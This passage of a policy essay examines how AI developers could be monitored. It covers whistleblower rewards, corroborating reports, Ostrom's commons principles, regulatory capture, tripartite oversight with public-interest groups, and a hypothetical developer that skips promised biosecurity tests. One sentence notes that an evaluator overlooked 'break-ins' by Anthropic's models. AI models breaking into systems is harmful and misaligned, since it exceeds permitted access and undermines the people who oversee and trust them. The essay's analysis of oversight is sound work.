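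Among the employees who spoke up and whose names became public, 82 percent said that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties. Given these consequences, the researchers found it surprising that anyone spoke up at all.

Money seems to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company that cheats the government and keep 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their income from government programmes, so their employees can often claim this reward. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14 percent in other industries. Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The researchers found no sign that the reward had led to more frivolous lawsuits.

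Whether a reward would persuade AI employees to report depends partly on the size of the fine. Suppose an engineer has $2 million in shares that the company could withhold and sees a 30 percent chance of losing them after making a report. The expected loss is $600,000, before counting any damage to the engineer's career. Even a reward of 30 percent of California's $1 million maximum fine would be only $300,000, whereas 1 percent of a €600 million EU fine would be €6 million. Neither California's law nor the EU's currently provides for a reward.

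Employees who report anonymously can still lose money if they own company shares. An engineer with $5 million in shares loses $500,000 if the report lowers their value by 10 percent. Requiring safety staff to hold fewer shares, or paying them more in cash, would reduce this conflict of interest.

Rewards based on fines can also discourage early reports. Worse frauds bring larger fines, so an employee who notices a small breach could gain by waiting for it to grow. For AI, the most valuable report comes before anyone is harmed, when there may be no fine to share. A fixed payment for a confirmed early warning would work better.

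### How could anyone check a claim?

Irrigators could dismiss a careless guard, but nobody appoints whistleblowers, and the public can't dismiss one who exaggerates. The employer can, but the law tries to restrain that power. Whistleblowers are therefore accountable in a weaker way. Whistleblower laws generally require them to reasonably believe that their report is true, and EU countries must penalise people who knowingly publish false information. People who make honest mistakes are still protected, so whoever receives a report has to determine whether it is true.

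Real breaches are easier to tell from false alarms when several people report the same thing. Suppose a developer has 3,000 employees, and each year 1 percent of them misunderstand something they see and report it, producing 30 mistaken reports. The company also commits two real breaches, each witnessed by ten people who each have a 50 percent chance of reporting it. The authorities receive 40 reports on average, of which only ten are correct. But if the mistaken reports all concern different things, an official who investigates only what at least two people have reported has a 99 percent chance of catching each real breach and investigates no false alarms.

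Now suppose that, after some dismissals, only one witness in ten dares to report. The chance that at least two people report a given breach falls from 99 to 26 percent. Retaliation therefore reduces the number of reports and makes the remaining ones harder to confirm, because an employee who does report is more likely to be the only one. These figures are invented. The method would fail if many employees believed the same false rumour.

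Documents help when there is only one witness. The New York Times could read the employees' emails, so it did not have to rely on their memory. It also spoke to independent security researchers, who had found flaws that gave access to OpenAI's source code and ChatGPT users' conversations. According to 杨, they said OpenAI had initially dismissed their reports as well. This makes the employees' description of the company more credible, though it doesn't prove that the executives were wrong about the tests.

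Asking employees for documents can spread dangerous information. An employee who reports that a model can help build a biological weapon may have to include the model's answer to prove it, and a journalist who receives that answer may not know which sentences are dangerous. Reports about security can also help thieves. An employee can avoid most of this risk by going to an authority with the power to demand test results, and telling it only the test's name and date and where the results are. The AI Office has that power, whereas a journalist or an outside evaluator would have to ask the company.

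## Should the monitors answer to the developers or to the public?

When an irrigation guard in Valencia neglected the job, the farmers who paid the guards ran short of water themselves. But if an AI developer's monitor is careless, the damage could fall on hospitals, banks and households that have no say in who checks the developer.

### When the whole industry prefers a weaker rule

Developers could share an interest in lax rules even if they trusted each other completely. Suppose five developers follow a rule that requires an extra month of testing, which costs them $50 million in total. The testing lowers by 5 percentage points the chance of an accident that would do $4 billion of damage, so it prevents $200 million of damage on average. If the developers would bear only a tenth of that damage, the rule saves them an average of $20 million, which is less than the testing costs. They would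 be better off without the rule, and a monitor who served them faithfully would tell them so, even though dropping it would cost everybody else an average of $180 million.

In this invented example, the developers would want to keep the rule only if they bore more than a quarter of the damage. Lost customers and stricter laws can increase their share, so a monitor who served developers would still try to prevent an accident large and obvious enough to ruin the industry. But the monitor would have much less reason to look for damage that nobody could trace to a developer.

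In her study, Ostrom excluded what she called asymmetrical pollution problems, such as a factory contaminating the river that a downstream town drinks from. The success of the irrigators she studied is therefore not evidence that an inspector who answered to the factory would protect the town.

Her third principle supports giving the public a say. As she explained it in Ingram and Hong's book, most of the people affected by how a group manages a resource can help make and change the rules. In a village, those people are mostly the resource's users. In AI, the fourth principle would make monitors answer to a few companies, while the third would let a much larger public help make the rules the monitors enforce.

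Ostrom also saw limits to applying village lessons to the whole world. She and four colleagues warned in *Revisiting the Commons* (1999) that rapid change makes past experience less useful. They also noted that people who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, but there is only one globe to experiment on.

### What developers know

Monitors who answer to developers have one large advantage because insiders know where to look. Ostrom described about 100 fishers in Alanya, Turkey, who draw lots for fishing spots each September and then move one spot along every day. Anyone who sneaks into a good spot is likely to meet the fisher whose turn it is. The fishers needed more than a decade of trial and error to work out this system, and Ostrom thought government officials could not have designed it without assigning staff to fish there full time. AI engineers similarly know which tests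 a hurried team is most likely to cut short.

Companies may also be more candid with a monitor they control, and INPO keeps its plant reports private to encourage such candor. But candor protects the public only if someone fixes the problems that companies disclose.

### What a government adds, and how an industry can capture it

A government can force a company to open its records, and voters can remove the government. According to Lawfare, 80 percent of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if that slows progress. Unlike an industry body, a monitor who answers to an elected government can therefore claim to act for people outside the industry.

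However, the government then has to make sure its own monitors do their job. The main danger is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the officials who regulate it. *Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive* traces the theory to a 1971 article by the economist George Stigler. Capture can happen without bribes, because officials who work with a company for years may sincerely come to share its view of which rules are unreasonable.

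In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) explain capture with a game, adapted from the political scientist John Scholz, about a company that emits sulphur. The table shows how much sulphur the company removes and how much compliance costs it.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

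If a company and its regulator cooperate, the company finds the cheapest way to cut pollution and the regulator overlooks technical violations. The company could save $1 million by evading the rules, but the regulator can deter this by becoming strict whenever the company evades and flexible again once it stops.

Now suppose the public values every 25 tons at $1 million. When the company evades, strictness gives the public a benefit of 3 instead of 2 (in millions of dollars), so a regulator who cares only about the public is strict. A captured regulator also cares about the company's costs. If *w* is the weight the regulator gives to those costs and 1 − *w* the weight given to the public's benefit, then

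flexibility is worth 2(1 − *w*) − *w* = 2 − 3*w*, and strictness is worth 3(1 − *w*) − 3*w* = 3 − 6*w*.

Once *w* is more than one third, the regulator chooses flexibility and stops responding to evasion, so the company keeps evading and the public loses 50 tons. A regulator just above that threshold might honestly deny being captured, because it still gives the public's benefit nearly twice as much weight as the company's costs.

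Some sympathy for companies can be useful because it makes officials less likely to insist on pointless requirements. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended consequences, and that researchers should study when a close relationship between the two serves the public rather than assume it never does.

### A third party at the table

The usual defences against capture are to rotate officials and limit their discretion. But as Ayres and Braithwaite's article *Tripartism* (1991) points out, these measures also make it harder for regulators and companies to learn to cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite would let the two keep working together but add a public-interest group with three rights:

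- The group gets all the information that the regulator has.
- It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
- It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

In the sulphur example, evading saves the company $1 million. If a group had a 50 percent chance of winning a lawsuit that cost the company more than $2 million, evading would no longer be profitable, even with a captured regulator. The group could also publicly criticise the regulator for doing nothing.

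Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. A safety representative elected by union members accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting with management afterwards and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case. Most Australian states had adopted a similar arrangement by the time the book was published.

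The third party can have interests of its own. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could help enforce rules on the quality of cars, because they buy many cars and know a lot about them. An AI equivalent might be an association of companies, such as Hugging Face, that host other people's data. A badly isolated test could harm these companies directly, and their engineers would understand the developer's explanations. They would be less suited to judging whether a chatbot harms children.

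Ayres and Braithwaite called their case for tripartism "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it works. They expected it to fail where the weaker party had no information or power of its own, so a consumer group would need money for lawyers and technical experts. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that they underestimated how subtly interest groups exert influence. For example, a group that depends on donations from AI companies could be as easy to capture as the regulator.

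### Who monitors the monitors?

Ayres and Braithwaite propose keeping each public-interest group's position open to challenge. Members could vote out a leader who had become too friendly with the industry, and another group could compete for the seat. Appointing another monitor to check the group wouldn't solve the problem, because that monitor would also need checking, and so on without end.

The threat of a challenge can work even when the challenger stays away. In the early 1980s, one of the two authors worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, which could afford to send representatives to only about 50 committees on product standards at a time. It sometimes declined an invitation but asked for the draft standard and the minutes. The committee then knew that the federation could step in if consumers were losing out.

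Somebody still has to choose which groups get the seats. Ayres and Braithwaite mention a proposal to give every citizen a state-funded voucher to assign to a group. The groups with the most vouchers could get the seats. This would reduce officials' power to pick a friendly group, though it might favour groups that are good at publicity over those that can understand a safety report.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some AI evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. An evaluator with such ties can run sound tests and be independent of the developers, but still have priorities that much of the public doesn't share.

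### When a second monitor adds something

Several kinds of monitor can check one another. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies* (Braithwaite, 2005) describes a system in which government regulators check whether an industry abuses its power to regulate itself, and citizens' groups watch both the industry and the government.

Extra monitors help only if they can notice different things. Suppose each of three monitors detects 60 percent of breaches. If they work from independent evidence, all three miss a breach only 0.4³ = 6.4 percent of the time. But if all three read the same company records, and those records leave out 40 percent of breaches, together they catch no more than 60 percent. An employee who remembers a missing event, or a victim with server logs, would help more than a fourth monitor reading the same records.

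Two evaluators may also soften the same finding because both hope for another contract from the developer. Each may also assume the other has already checked something. Anthropic and its testing partner, for example, both overlooked the break-ins by Anthropic's models. Giving each monitor a separate task, and having one repeat a sample of the other's work, would reduce this risk.

### Six parts of accountability

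One group can appoint a monitor, another can pay it, and a third can decide what happens after a bad finding, so the choice between answering to the developers and answering to the public is too simple. The table shows how these roles are divided for the five kinds of monitor in late 2026.

| | Rival developers | Industry body (Frontier Model Forum) | Safety institute | Outside evaluator | Employees |
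|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | The rival itself, with the developer's agreement for non-public access | Board of company representatives | Government | Usually the developer | The developer, usually for another job |
| Who pays | The rival | Member companies | Taxpayers | Donors or clients | The developer |
| Who receives findings | The developer; often the public | Members | The developer and government | The developer; often the public | Managers, authorities or journalists |
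| Who can publish | The rival | The Forum, within its members' agreement | Government, within confidentiality rules | The evaluator, after agreed redactions | The employee, at some risk |
| Who can dismiss or shut out | The developer can end access | The board | Government; in the UK and US, the developer can refuse access | The developer can end access | The developer, within whistleblower law |
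| What sanction follows | Bad publicity | None under the sharing agreement | Fines or withdrawal from the market in the EU; none in the UK or US | Usually whatever the developer decides | Depends on who receives the report |

The developer can dismiss most of these monitors or cut off their access, which has much the same effect, although some organisations can survive it. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research wrote that being "blackballed" by developers would be disappointing but would not threaten the organisation's existence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and could easily become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

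Changing who pays would therefore help, as it did when researchers paid pollution auditors in Gujarat from a central fund. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a neutral organisation that would accredit evaluators and provide funding.

A draft federal bill would instead have the government license and supervise auditors, though large developers would still hire their own (DLA Piper, 2026). An auditor who ignored a serious breach to please one client could then lose the right to work for any of these developers. However, auditors would still have to please clients in the many cases the government never checked.

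Dividing accountability lets each side blame the other when something goes wrong. Supporters of a FINRA for AI see its mix of industry funding and government supervision as a strength. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) also supports the idea, but notes that the same publication had argued a year earlier for abolishing such bodies, on the grounds that they are opaque and unaccountable and hold powers that belong to government. Whether someone outside the industry has a duty to act on a bad finding matters more than how many groups share control of a monitor.

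### A developer skips a promised test

Suppose a developer has published a promise that, before its staff use a new model, it will spend two weeks testing whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. In 2028, an evaluator working inside the company finds no test results for the latest model, which staff have been using for a month. Computing records show that nobody ran the tests. What happens next depends on whom the evaluator answers to.

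If the evaluator answers to the developer, it reports to the company's safety team and the board committee. They can order the tests immediately, which may be the fastest way to reduce the danger, or decide that the tests were unnecessary. The evaluator may be able to publish the finding, but the company can redact some of the evidence and choose another evaluator next year.

If an industry body did the monitoring, members that had spent two weeks on their own tests would want a company that skipped them to do the same. Their experts could judge whether the missing results were important, and the body might get the tests done within days by threatening to suspend the company. But if half the members had skipped the same tests, they might prefer to declare the tests out of date. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could face this problem.

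Illinois has passed the first US state law that requires independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material departure from the framework. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

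The attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. The law's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day. Even the smallest of these companies takes in more than the maximum fine each day, so one that launched its model two weeks early might think the fine worth paying. Only the attorney general can sue under the law.

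The law would also do nothing about a weak promise. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the audit checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether its safeguards are adequate. If the company had promised two hours of testing and done two hours, it would pass.

**The government and a public-interest group.** Under tripartism, a public-interest group would receive the same report as the attorney general. It could ask at the meeting what staff had done with the model during the month, and whether the company had skipped tests before. If the attorney general accepted a vague promise to do better, the group could take the company to court. A group that wanted publicity might sue over a test that finished a day late, so a judge would need the power to dismiss trivial cases quickly.

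The group would be most useful when officials know about a breach and don't want to act. It would add much less when officials don't know, because it would depend on the same report they do. A group with its own sources among employees could do better in that case, but only if those employees could talk to it without losing their jobs.

### Judging a monitor whose reports are secret

The full report on the skipped tests might have to stay secret, because it could describe which questions about biological weapons the company normally asks and which answers worry it most. Secrecy is a serious problem for tripartism, because Ayres and Braithwaite wanted many competing groups to have the regulator's information. If only three vetted people outside government can read a report, other groups can't easily tell whether those three have become too friendly with the developer.

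Much of what the public needs to know about a monitor is less dangerous to publish. A monitor could report how many days it spent on site, which kinds of records it requested, how often the company refused, and how many serious problems remained after three months. In the hypothetical case, the monitor could disclose that the company had skipped a promised test and still keep the test questions secret.

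A government could also test the monitor. With the monitored developer's help, it could hide ten harmless but realistic faults in a set of test records and count how many the monitor finds. A monitor that found only two would have to explain why it missed the rest. Only a few of the developer's staff should know about the test, since they could tell the monitor where to look.

Two monitors who work independently can help estimate how many problems both have missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way. They tag some fish, release them, and later see what share of a second catch has tags. Suppose one monitor finds 20 flaws in a developer's safeguards, another finds 15, and 10 are the same. The second monitor found half of the first one's flaws, so if it finds all flaws equally easily, its 15 are probably about half of the total. That suggests there are about 30 flaws, of which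 the two have found 25 and missed about five. They can publish these numbers without describing any of the flaws. But some flaws are much harder to find, and both monitors are likely to miss those, so the true total would probably be higher.

Old reports can also become safe to examine once the company has fixed the flaws or withdrawn the model. Illinois will require developers to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy the model and for five years afterwards. An investigator who later obtained it could compare it with the published copy to see whether the company had removed dangerous details or merely embarrassing ones. The investigator might also find that the auditor had never asked for the missing test results.
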